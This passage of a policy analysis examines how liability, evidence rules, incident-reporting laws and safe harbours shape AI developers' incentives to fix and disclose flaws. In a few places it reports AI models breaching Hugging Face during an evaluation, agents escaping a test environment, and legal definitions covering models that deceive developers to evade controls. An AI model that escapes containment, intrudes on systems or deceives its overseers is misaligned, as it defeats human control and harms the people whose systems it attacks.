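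The trial did not test the *Ault* rule. Los Angeles Superior Court's *Minute Order* (2025) lists K.G.M.'s remaining claims as negligence and negligent failure to warn, so California's exclusion barred her from using any change Meta made after her injuries to prove fault. Kuhl does not appear to have ruled on whether jurors could hear about later teen safety features for another purpose. The ChatGPT cases could be the first major test of how *Ault* applies to software that changes every few weeks.

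Kuhl largely refused YouTube's request to exclude user complaints, because they could show that the company had reason to know it was causing harm (Daily Journal's *Snap exits first teen trial while key rulings steer social media litigation* (2026)). She did exclude broad, unfiltered compilations and some inflammatory complaints about content the plaintiffs had never seen. If a chatbot developer received a complaint in April that led to a fix in June, the complaint would probably count as evidence of what the developer knew in May.

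In a federal case brought by states against Meta, the two sides reversed their usual positions. MLex reported that Meta's opponents, apparently the attorneys general, asked the judge to stop Meta from telling jurors about platform and policy changes it made after the period covered by discovery. They presumably feared that jurors would award less, as in Chao's snowboard trial. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers denied most of the states' requests in July 2026, according to MLex's *Meta loses bid to block evidence from trial against state AGs* (2026), but the article does not single out the request about later changes.

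The judge also denied all five of Meta's motions. One sought to exclude evidence that the company had failed to warn users about overuse, and she wrote that granting it would "effectively disembowel the case" by removing evidence of what Meta knew and decided internally. The trial opened in August, the same month Meta settled with state attorneys general. The states suing OpenAI will probably seek the same kind of internal evidence.

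### Did fear of liability delay any of these changes?

Whether the companies look fast or slow depends on where the count starts.

| Change | Days after the death | Days after the family sued |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI's first changes for teenagers, October 2024 | 237 | 0 |
| Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for under-18s, November 2025 | 636 | 399 |
| OpenAI's post about long conversations, August 2025 | 137 | 0 |
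| OpenAI's parental controls, September 2025 | 171 | 34 |
| OpenAI's final withdrawal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT, February 2026 | 308 | 171 |

(The first two rows count from Sewell Setzer's death and his mother's suit, the others from Adam Raine's death and his parents' suit.)

Character.AI must have prepared its first changes before Garcia sued, because retraining or redesigning a chatbot takes more than a few hours. The lawsuit may have determined when the company announced them. A company may also learn of a death only when a lawyer or reporter calls, in which case lawsuits speed up fixes because the company learns from them what went wrong. The dates don't show whether either company knew earlier and waited.

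Publicity can lead a company to fix a flaw even when no one has sued over it. In August 2025 Reuters published Meta's internal guidelines for its chatbots, which had permitted romantic conversations with children. About two weeks later Meta said it was training the chatbots not to discuss romance, self-harm or suicide with teenagers. The parental controls that followed the Raines' suit took longer, but building new accounts for families may be harder than retraining a model to refuse a subject.

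Some evidence suggests that liability itself led to fixes. Bloomberg Government's *Social Media Verdicts Spur Online Product Safety Reassessments* (2026) reports that after the K.G.M. verdict and another against Meta in the same week, companies began to refocus their products on children's safety, particularly by checking users' ages. Such reports usually rely on lawyers who advise these companies and have an interest in describing the risk as serious.

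Fixing a chatbot used by hundreds of millions of people should also lower its developer's total liability, even if the fix helps people who are already suing. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of its weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Suppose that 30 people hurt by earlier versions are suing, that a fix raises each one's chance of winning by ten percentage points, and that one future injury in five leads to a paid claim of the same size as theirs. A fix that costs nothing then saves the developer money if it prevents more than 15 injuries, which is one for every 80,000 of those 1.2 million people.

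On those figures, a company that cared only about money would make the fix even if jurors were certain to hear about it. OpenAI's quick fixes are therefore weak evidence about what a developer would do when a flaw has already hurt many people and will hurt few more. OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o is closer to that situation, because few people still used the model. But running an old model costs money, so OpenAI probably saved money by withdrawing it, whatever the legal risk.

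No employee or lawyer of OpenAI or Character.AI appears to have said publicly that fear of liability delayed a safety change. The whistleblowers cited by the state attorneys general reportedly described a different problem, a company that rushed from one release to the next without enough testing. Newsday reported that Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified in the K.G.M. trial that it was hard to imagine a case in which "prioritizing safety isn't good for revenue". His testimony is weak evidence because he was speaking to a jury as an executive of a defendant.

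One would also expect silence if lawyers had delayed fixes, because their advice is normally privileged and a company that admitted to leaving a danger in place for legal reasons would risk punitive damages. The disputed allegation that Meta's lawyers told researchers to remove findings became public only because a judge set the privilege aside, and it concerned research rather than a fix. If a developer decides against a fix, outsiders see an unchanged chatbot and cannot tell whether the company considered changing it.

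Discovery in San Francisco could provide better evidence. Software teams usually record when someone proposes a change, when it passes its tests and when users receive it. If OpenAI's records showed that safeguards were ready weeks before release, and no technical or commercial reason explained the delay, the plaintiffs could ask who had caused it. The delay would be most suspicious if OpenAI took longer to release finished safeguards for flaws already at issue in a lawsuit than for other flaws.

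## Laws that make AI developers report incidents, 2025 and 2026

If developers had to report flaws, outsiders would depend less on lawsuits to learn about them. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws requiring some AI developers to report some incidents to the authorities. Illinois has too, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The California and New York laws cover only extreme events, and the EU has postponed part of its law until at least December 2027.

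### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations, or have started to. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), they must report a "critical safety incident", which means any of the following:

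- a catastrophe, in which a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage, and a model contributed by helping to create a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading human control;
- a loss of control over a model that kills or injures someone;
- a death or injury that results from someone stealing, altering or gaining access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves;
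- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe (unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it).

The developer must report the incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report must include the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether the developer was using the model internally.

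SB 53 does not directly require developers to fix anything, but those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a framework that covers how they respond to critical safety incidents. If a company's framework promises to withdraw a model after a loss of control, the state can penalize the company for leaving the model in use. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI may have broken SB 53 by releasing new models without the risk assessments it had committed to publishing. A company that had promised less would have avoided the accusation and the risk of a penalty, so lawyers have a reason to keep such promises vague.

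New York's governor signed the final version of the state legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026). The act copies California's list of incidents but requires developers to report most of them within only 72 hours, to an office in the Department of Financial Services. The 72 hours start when the developer concludes that an incident has happened, or knows enough to reasonably believe so. In California, by contrast, a developer could argue that it had suspicions for months but "discovered" the incident only when its investigation ended. New York's office may also write rules requiring developers to report what happened after an incident, which could include whether they fixed the flaw.

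Neither law defines "loss of control". If a chatbot encourages a user's suicide, the developer can argue that the chatbot behaved badly but remained under control. On that reading, neither law would require the developer to report a death like those in the ChatGPT lawsuits.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident more broadly, as a malfunction that leads directly or indirectly to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. Article 73 requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems, such as software for screening job applicants, to report these incidents to the national authority that supervises products on the market. After becoming aware of an incident, they have 15 days to report it in most cases, 10 days for a death, and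 two days for a critical infrastructure failure or a widespread breach of consumers' rights.

Article 73 also requires the company, after reporting, to investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. During the investigation, it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. This could briefly delay a fix, but the developer of a hosted system can keep a copy of the faulty version and notify the authorities the same day.

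Article 73 took effect on 2 August 2026 but has little to apply to yet, because a month earlier the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) had postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. Those rules now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The postponement could discourage some fixes. If a high-risk system is already on the market when the rules start, they apply to it only if its design later changes significantly, and the regulation's wording makes no exception for changes that improve safety. For example, a company might find in 2028 that its old hiring software unfairly rejects disabled applicants. It would take on all the duties for high-risk systems, including incident reporting, if it rebuilt the software, but not if it made a small patch or did nothing. Systems intended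 for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Until December 2027, companies have an incentive to rebuild flawed software because they can do so without triggering the rules.

Since August 2025, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, a category meant for the most powerful models, to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The Commission gained the power to fine these developers in August 2026. Article 55 does not explicitly require developers to carry out the measures they report, but it separately requires them to reduce systemic risks. A death linked to a chatbot in Europe is more likely to fall under Article 55 than a similar death in California under SB 53, because the EU rules count indirect causes and do not require anyone to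 show a loss of control.

### Who can see the reports

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU, high-risk systems | EU, models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In practice, starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | December 2027 or August 2028 | August 2025 |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days | Without undue delay |
| Does it require a fix? | Only if the developer's framework promises one | Only if the developer's framework promises one | Yes | It requires a report on possible fixes and a general effort to reduce risk |
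| Is the report secret? | Exempt from public records requests | Exempt from public records requests | Authorities must protect confidential information | Authorities must protect confidential information |
| Can a plaintiff get it? | Probably, from the developer | Probably, from the developer | Harder in Europe, easier in a US lawsuit | Harder in Europe, easier in a US lawsuit |
| Maximum fine for silence | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover if the AI Office is in charge; otherwise each country decides | €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover |

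(The American fines apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The EU fines use whichever figure is higher for a large company. The AI Office handles most high-risk systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.)

Californians will learn little from the reports themselves. Even the copies sent to state legislators may have passages removed to protect trade secrets, according to CalMatters (2025). Starting in 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual summary that groups the incidents together and leaves out names. So few companies train models this large that readers may still be able to guess which one was involved.

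The exemption from public records requests limits what the state must release to the public, but it does not limit what a company must hand over in a lawsuit. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act creates a privilege, and both preserve existing legal rights and remedies. A plaintiff could therefore ask the developer for its copy of the report. The RAISE Act expressly creates no new right to sue over a violation, but a plaintiff can still bring an ordinary negligence claim. Congress gave companies much stronger protection when it barred the use of official air-crash reports in damages suits.

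California and New York require reports to include information that could damage the developer. To report a loss of control that injured someone, the developer has to explain why it thinks the incident qualifies, and that explanation covers much of what the injured person needs to prove about the cause. New York's RAISE Act lets the developer argue later that somebody else was responsible. California's SB 53 has no such clause, though a cautious lawyer would presumably write only that the loss of control "may have caused" the injury.

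European courts generally order much less disclosure between opponents than American courts do, although new product liability rules let judges order more disclosure starting on 9 December 2026. A plaintiff might obtain an incident report more easily in a US lawsuit, where they can request the copy a company keeps in San Francisco even if it sent the report to EU regulators.

### Is it cheaper to stay silent?

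An incident report is evidence that the developer knew about a problem by a certain date. Suppose a developer reports on 10 May that it lost control of an AI agent and that the agent then injured someone. If the same flaw injures a second person in July, that person can use the report to show that the developer had known for two months. Rule 407 would not exclude the report, because reporting a flaw is not a measure to fix it. If the developer fixes the flaw in May, the report is much less damaging to the developer, because fewer people will be injured later and be able to use it.

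California's and New York's fines can be too small to make a developer report an incident if it considers only what it might owe the people already hurt. Suppose an incident injures 20 people, and a report would raise each one's chance of winning $2 million by ten percentage points. Reporting would add $4 million to the developer's expected damages (20 × 0.1 × $2 million). California could fine the developer at most $1 million for a single failure to report, so silence would be cheaper even if the state were certain to find out. New York's fine for a first violation would bring the total to $2 million. In the EU, a company with $20 billion in annual revenue could be fined $600 million, so reporting would be cheaper if the chance of getting caught were above about one in 150.

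The threat of punitive damages could change the American result. If plaintiffs have an even chance of discovering that the developer didn't report the incident, and the jury then adds $10 million in punitive damages, staying silent costs the developer an average of $5 million before any fine. In that case, liability gives the developer a stronger reason to report than SB 53 does.

A developer can also avoid the choice by not looking for incidents, just as it can skip a safety test. New York's "reasonable belief" standard applies to a company that ignores what its engineers have told it, but not to one that never asks them to check.

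The best protection against this may be SB 53's rules for employees who handle the risk of critical incidents. The law bars developers from punishing these employees for reporting a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general or to certain managers. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal channel and pass their concerns to officers and directors at least once a quarter. In California, punitive damages against a company generally require that an officer, director or managing agent committed or approved the wrongdoing. Directors who have received an engineer's warning will find it much harder to claim that they didn't know about the danger.

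### Proposals for confidential reporting

Several researchers want AI regulators to copy aviation's confidential reporting systems. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on incidents involving AI agents, proposes that the EU combine its reporting duty with a policy of not punishing people who report and of removing identifying details, as an EU aviation regulation already does. It also warns that companies may under-report if they fear exposing their intellectual property. It suggests that standard reports use broad categories instead of written accounts, with different levels of detail for the public, for researchers who want to reproduce the incident, and for courts.

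*Beyond Training* (2026) draws on Chatzipanagiotis's argument for separating incident reports from liability and creating independent investigators. It warns that without separate investigators, companies tend to suppress reports or regulators politicize them. The European Commission, by contrast, lists accountability as a purpose of Article 73 reports, along with detecting risks early, in material published with its draft guidance. A company that expects a regulator to use a report against it will probably disclose less.

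The main objection to confidential reporting is that it could deny injured people the evidence they need. A public entry reading "harmful advice, health, one death" would not help a family show what a chatbot told their son or when the developer learned of the danger. They need the conversation, the test results and earlier complaints. A law could protect the report but leave those records open to discovery, as American law does for hospitals. That would remove much of the objection if families knew an incident had happened, but a family that blames an illness for the death may never ask for the records. Any confidential scheme should therefore require the developer to notify people it knows were harmed, although this would bring back some of the lawsuits that confidentiality was meant to discourage.

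A smaller concession would be to let developers report incidents without admitting fault, as manufacturers of household goods already can. An injured person would lose only an admission of fault, which the developer's lawyers would probably have avoided anyway.

### What companies disclosed in July 2026 and afterwards

The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face became public without a reporting law. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* reports that Hugging Face described the breach in a blog post on 16 July, before the public knew that an AI developer was involved. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its own models had caused the breach during an evaluation. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that OpenAI called it an "unprecedented cyber incident" and promised to support a joint investigation.

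This is weak evidence that OpenAI would disclose an incident nobody else knew about, because Hugging Face had already told the public about the attack and could have traced it to OpenAI. The first announcement also left a lot out. Three days later, AI executives were calling for more details (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*), and OpenAI did not publish its technical account until late August.

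Anthropic and Meta also said in the weeks after the attack that their models had broken into real systems during testing, Axios reported. If neither company was about to be exposed, their statements are better evidence of willingness to disclose. But OpenAI had already taken most of the bad publicity, so coming forward then was relatively unlikely to hurt their reputations.

SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face incident, and Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called that a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Nobody appears to have been killed or injured, and the damage seems to have been far below the law's $1 billion threshold. The clause on deceptive models comes closest to applying, but it requires deception aimed at the developer and a higher risk of catastrophe. Even if the law had applied, it would have required only a short confidential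 report, so the public learned more from OpenAI's own account.

In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law the company had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The request may have been sincere, but it was also in OpenAI's interest. If only one developer discloses incidents, it looks more dangerous than its competitors, and a law that requires all of them to disclose removes that disadvantage.

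OpenAI continued to disclose incidents after state attorneys general wrote to it on 4 August. *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) cites two news reports from September. In one, OpenAI said it was working on a framework for more disclosure. In the other, dated 26 September, it said its agents had escaped a secure test environment the previous weekend and that it was pausing training for a second time. So the threat of legal action did not stop the company from announcing a new failure within about a week, or from pausing training, which is costly. Outsiders can't tell how many other incidents it did not disclose.

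### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for documents on 14 October. A person familiar with the investigation said each demand was more than 50 pages long and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). OpenAI replied that it would "engage constructively" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*). Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on the day the company was pitching its planned share offering to investors. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI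 safety probe*).

Complying with a legal demand is weak evidence of willingness to disclose. The FTC acted a few months after both companies had publicly admitted to incidents, so other developers may conclude that candour leads to an investigation. But the FTC might have acted anyway, since Hugging Face had already reported its breach and the attorneys general were already investigating OpenAI. A company that had concealed a similar incident would also have more to fear from a 50-page demand than one that had already described it.

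Federal law generally keeps documents that the FTC obtains this way out of public records requests. Plaintiffs can still ask the companies for whatever they gave the agency, so incident records compiled for one FTC demand can be used in many later lawsuits.

The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC may compare what the companies told customers about safety with their incident records. A developer can reduce the risk of a mismatch by fixing flaws so that its claims are true, or by making fewer claims about safety, which costs less.

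## Safe harbours and time to cure, 2024 to 2026

Reporting laws add to what a developer can lose by admitting a flaw. Some lawmakers have tried the opposite approach, a safe harbour, which protects developers from penalties or lawsuits if they meet certain conditions. A cure period is a narrower version that gives a company a set time to correct a violation without penalty.

Whether such protection encourages fixes depends on what a company must do to get it and whom it stops from suing. Colorado and Texas have protected companies that find or correct violations, but only from action by the state attorney general. Two bills would have given AI developers immunity from lawsuits by injured people in return for publishing documents or obtaining a certificate, even if the developers left their models unchanged.

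### Finding and curing a violation

Colorado's 2024 AI Act came closest to rewarding developers for finding their own flaws. It required reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI used in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), a company sued by the attorney general had a defence if it had discovered and cured the violation through an internal review, feedback it had encouraged, or adversarial testing (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave). The Act set no deadline for the cure, but the company had to prove that it had met these conditions and that it followed a recognized framework for managing AI risks.

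In *SB 189*, a comparison of Colorado's old and new laws, Rice (2026) explains that the Act also required developers to tell the attorney general when they discovered discrimination. A company could therefore have used the defence when its own report had alerted the state. But the defence did not apply to private lawsuits, so a job applicant rejected by biased software could still have sued under discrimination law and asked for the test results.

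No company used the defence, because the Act never took effect. The Denver Chamber complained in its *2024 Legislative Session Recap* (2024) that businesses had no chance to cure a violation, presumably because the Act did not require the state to warn them before suing. Colorado postponed the Act from February to June 2026. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* reports that after a federal lawsuit challenged the Act, the attorney general said he would not enforce it while a replacement was pending. The governor signed the replacement on 14 May 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) reports that it takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a court challenge by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, delays it.

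The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), drops the duty of care, the reports to the attorney general and the defence for self-discovered violations. It mainly requires companies to keep records and tell people when AI has influenced a decision about them. If the attorney general thinks a violation can be cured, the company has 60 days after receiving a notice to cure it. This will often mean sending a missing document rather than correcting software. A company that used a biased hiring model but gave the right notices would comply with this law, although the bias could still violate discrimination law.

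The new law still allows private lawsuits under product liability and discrimination law. It also voids contract terms that would make a developer's customer pay for the developer's own part in discrimination, so a developer can't use a contract to remove its financial reason to fix a biased model.

The attorney general does not have to offer the 60 days to a company that violated the law knowingly or repeatedly. Without this exception, a company could ignore a violation until the state noticed it. But the exception may also leave a company that finds its own violation and takes a month to correct it with less protection than one that never looked. The 2024 defence avoided this problem by requiring the company to find the violation itself.

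Colorado's new law requires the attorney general to report each year, from January 2028, how many cure periods the state offered and how many companies failed to meet them. Those figures will show how often companies respond to an official warning, but not whether they would have acted without one. The cure provision expires on 1 January 2030.

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* has a similar cure period. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to IAPP's *Governor signs Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*. The attorney general must notify a company in writing and wait 60 days before suing. The state cannot sue if the company has by then cured the violation, changed its policies to prevent another, and sent documents showing what it did. Those documents could help a private plaintiff who obtained them in discovery. A company that fails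 to cure faces a penalty of $10,000 to $12,000 for a curable violation, $80,000 to $200,000 for an incurable one, and $2,000 to $40,000 a day for one that continues.

A company in Texas can also avoid liability to the state if it discovers the violation through testing or feedback. Unlike Colorado's 2024 defence, the Texas defence does not mention a cure. Read literally, it protects a company that tests its system, finds a violation and does nothing. A court might reject that reading, since the legislature is very unlikely to have wanted to protect a company that ignored its own test results.

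Neither protection matters much for accidental flaws, because most of the Texas act's prohibitions concern intentional wrongdoing. For example, a developer violates the rule on self-harm only if its system "intentionally aims" to encourage it. A developer whose chatbot encourages suicide because of poor training would not violate the rule. Private plaintiffs cannot sue over violations of the act, but under its most natural reading they can still bring ordinary negligence and product liability claims.

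### Publishing what the developer knows

The *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill, would make AI developers immune from civil liability for errors their AI made while a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, was using it to serve a client. The immunity would override state law. Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the bill in June 2025, and the Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee. It does not appear to have become law, although its proposed starting date was 1 December 2025.

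To qualify for this protection, the developer would have to publish the instructions that shape the model's behaviour, including the system prompt, and a model card describing how it trained and tested the model. It could withhold trade secrets only if they were unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each omission in writing. It would also have to tell professionals about the system's known limitations and the ways it can fail.

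The developer would have 30 days to update these documents after discovering a serious new way for the system to fail. If it missed that deadline, it would lose its immunity only for later injuries caused by the missing update. The bill would therefore reward developers for warning about a flaw, which is one kind of fix, but would not require them to make the model safer. A developer could still lose its immunity for leaving a known flaw in place if a court found this reckless.

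The time limit starts when the developer "discovers" the problem, so a developer that never tests its model could keep its immunity without warning anybody. Injured people could argue that failing to test was reckless, but recklessness is harder to prove than ordinary carelessness.

### Earning a certificate

An early version of California's SB 813, from March 2025, would have let the attorney general authorize private organizations to certify AI models and applications. If a certified system injured someone or damaged property, the certificate would have been a complete defence except against claims of intentional misconduct. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the defence would have covered both the system's developer and the companies that used it.

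In April 2025 the bill's author agreed to weaken this protection to a presumption that the developer had taken due care. A plaintiff could have rebutted it with evidence such as a test record showing that the developer knew of the flaw. By July 2026 the bill had become a plan for voluntary safety standards and qualified auditors. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) lists no immunity or presumption among the bill's provisions at that stage.

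California's governor approved SB 813 on 9 September 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, describes it as a voluntary framework for independent assessments and does not mention protection from lawsuits in his summary. An independent assessment could still help a developer show a jury that it was careful.

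### One flaw under three rules

Suppose a hospital's doctors use an AI assistant to choose drug doses. On day 1, the developer's testers find that the assistant sometimes recommends a dangerous dose for people with kidney disease. The flaw injures one patient on day 20. It injures a second on day 60 if the developer has not fixed it by then.

The three rules in the table are modelled on the Texas cure period, the RISE Act and the March 2025 version of SB 813. In this hypothetical case, the flaw violates the law with the cure period, and the attorney general sends a notice on day 10, so the developer has until day 70 to cure the violation. The developer updates its documents on day 25, and the system stays certified throughout.

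| | Cure rule | Disclosure rule | Certification rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer corrects the model on day 40 | The state cannot sue, but the first patient can | The first patient cannot sue the developer, unless it was reckless | The first patient cannot sue, unless the misconduct was intentional |
| Developer corrects the model on day 90 | The state can sue from day 70, and both patients can sue | Neither patient can sue the developer, unless it was reckless | Neither patient can sue, unless the misconduct was intentional |

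Under the cure rule, waiting the extra 50 days adds $400,000 to the developer's expected damages if the second patient has a 20 per cent chance of winning $2 million. Texas's daily penalty for a continuing violation could add another $40,000 to $800,000 for the 20 days after the deadline. Under the other two rules, the delay adds no damages as long as the developer keeps its immunity.

The cure deadline depends on when the attorney general sends the notice, which may have little to do with when the developer found the flaw. If the notice arrived on day 45 instead, the developer would have until day 105, so a correction on day 90 would meet the deadline. If the state never learned of the flaw, there would be no deadline. Colorado's 2024 defence could have covered both correction dates, because the developer found the flaw through its own testing. Texas's testing defence might cover them too.

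The disclosure rule could prevent the second injury even if the model stays the same. A doctor who reads the warning on day 25 might check the dose on day 60. If the developer doesn't update its documents by day 31 and the missing warning causes the second injury, that patient can sue. The first patient still can't, because the first injury happened before the deadline.

Certification could delay the correction. SB 813 required certifiers to decide which updates would need a new certificate. If the corrected model needed one and the review took 35 days, a developer that released it on day 40 would have no protection until day 75. The developer might keep the dangerous but certified version running instead. Certifiers could avoid this by exempting urgent safety fixes or reviewing them after release. They could also withdraw the old certificate, since SB 813 expected developers to tell certifiers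 about any risks they found.

### What immunity does to the reason for a fix

In the first section's inequality, a fix adds legal risk in past cases and prevents the cost of future claims. Under immunity nobody can sue, so both amounts are zero, and the developer weighs the cost of the work against reasons other than private lawsuits.

Whether this helps depends on when the developer finds the flaw. The table shows how much the developer would gain from a fix that costs nothing in each of the first section's two invented cases.

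| | Flaw found early | Flaw found late |
|---|---|---|
| Jurors hear about the fix | Gains $18 million | Loses $38 million |
| Rule 407 keeps the fix from every jury hearing a past case | Gains $20 million | Gains $2 million |
| Nobody can sue | Gains nothing | Gains nothing |

Immunity removes the penalty for fixing a flaw late, but also the reward for fixing it early. Rule 407 does better in both cases if it works as intended, because it stops the fix from being used to prove fault and leaves the threat of future lawsuits in place. It often falls short, as the disputes over feasibility show. Even so, a legislature that wants developers to fix more flaws would do better to strengthen the rule's protection for fixes than to grant immunity for the flaws.

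A safe harbour can restore the incentive to fix flaws by making prompt correction one of its conditions. The RISE Act would set that condition only for documents. SB 813 required certifiers to plan for certified developers that stopped meeting the standard, but let the certifiers decide what those developers had to do.

### Certainty and candour

Supporters of safe harbours argue that developers need to know what the law requires. Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, thinks doing nothing is the riskiest course for the AI industry, because judges could extend strict liability to AI without a legislature voting for it. He suggests two compromises. Developers could accept a central regulator in exchange for complete or partial protection from lawsuits, or they could gain protection by following the industry's best practices, while remaining free to use other methods and rely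 on insurance.

Ball's second option leaves room for a company that has a better idea than the standard. He concedes that courts have eroded legal limits of this kind before, so the option might not provide lasting certainty. It also does not specify how quickly the best practices would require a company to fix a flaw.

Uncertainty about liability can discourage companies from using AI at all. *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), part of a report by the US Commerce Department agency NTIA, cites a comment from the Association for Intelligent Information Management. The association said that insurers had long had AI that could analyse images of car crashes but had been afraid to use it because of potential liability. This is an argument for clearer rules, though not necessarily more lenient ones.

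The argument about candour bears more directly on whether developers fix flaws. NTIA suggested that a safe harbour might help companies share safety information with one another. If one developer found that a certain kind of prompt defeats its filters and warned its competitors, they could fix their own. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends that governments make voluntary reporting easier and clarify liability. Neither goal requires immunity for the injury itself. A law could protect the shared warning, as existing law protects hospitals' confidential error reports, and still let plaintiffs sue over the flaw.

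Few commenters to NTIA discussed safe harbours. Some doubted that AI companies should have them, while several wanted them for independent researchers who test AI systems. Protecting researchers seems easier to justify, because they can expose a flaw without having caused it, and injured people can still bring claims against the developer.

### Paper compliance and uncompensated victims

NTIA also quotes The Future Society, a nonprofit, which warned that companies might commission audits mainly to evade liability, a practice it called "liability-washing". In its analysis of SB 813, the California Senate Judiciary Committee predicted that a certified developer would have little economic reason to do more than the certificate required, and that certifiers competing for customers might lower their standards. It added that companies using certified systems would have a reason not to examine them,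 since the companies could be held liable only for intentional misconduct.

Academics and other experts who supported SB 813 replied that independent specialists could update standards faster than a government agency. Faster updates would help if the certifiers wanted strict standards, but certifiers would still have an interest in pleasing the developers who paid them. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become a certifier. The attorney general could have revoked a certifier's authority, for instance after a certified system caused significant harm, but people already hurt would still have had no claim.

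Industry groups also opposed the bill, which suggests that they did not consider immunity enough to justify the bill's conditions. TechNet wanted California to rely on established standards organizations and complained that the bill gave industry too small a role. The California Chamber of Commerce objected to vague terms such as "heightened care". Developers would have had to satisfy those terms to get a certificate, so the vagueness made the promised protection uncertain.

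The most direct objection is that somebody has to bear the cost of an injury. The Consumer Attorneys of California, whose members represent injured people, argued that courts could already treat compliance with a good standard as evidence of reasonable care, and saw no reason for victims to lose their claims if the standard was poor. Their approach gives developers less certainty but leaves them a reason to fix flaws that the standard missed.

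Lummis denied that her bill created "blanket immunity". In *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), she argued that professionals would remain responsible for their advice and would know more about the tools they used. But to recover damages from a doctor, a patient usually has to prove that the doctor was careless. If the AI recommended a plausible dose and the documents mentioned no problem, the doctor may have acted reasonably, in which case the patient could not successfully sue anyone. The AI Now Institute's *Reject Federal Sandbox and Civil Immunity Bills* objects instead that such bills block states from making and enforcing their own AI laws.

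One of Ball's readers replied similarly to his preferred long-term solution, in which AI developers and their customers divide the risk by contract. Someone injured by another person's AI has signed no contract with the developer. The reader argued that a careless developer should bear the loss because it could have prevented the injury more cheaply than a bystander could. Ball had proposed that the contracts include compensation for third parties, but a bystander would have no say in the amount.

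### Catastrophes and Anthropic's draft bill

Ball argues that lawsuits give companies only a weak reason to prevent catastrophes, because the possible losses are so extreme that managers avoid thinking about them. He suggests narrow technical standards for these risks, possibly in exchange for protection from lawsuits. His argument is a better reason to add standards than to remove liability, since even a small incentive to fix a dangerous flaw is worth keeping if it doesn't interfere with the standards.

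Anthropic has argued for binding standards of this kind. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing of the most powerful models by qualified outsiders, and for the government to block or reverse the release of models that did not meet high safety standards. The Assembly committee's analysis of SB 813 quotes his essay and an accompanying framework, which proposed exploring a licensing system for evaluators.

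On 16 October 2026, Politico published an apparently less demanding bill that Anthropic had been circulating confidentially in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Their criticism was fair for flaws that are serious but not catastrophic, such as bad medical advice, because the government could not use this power to block a model over them.

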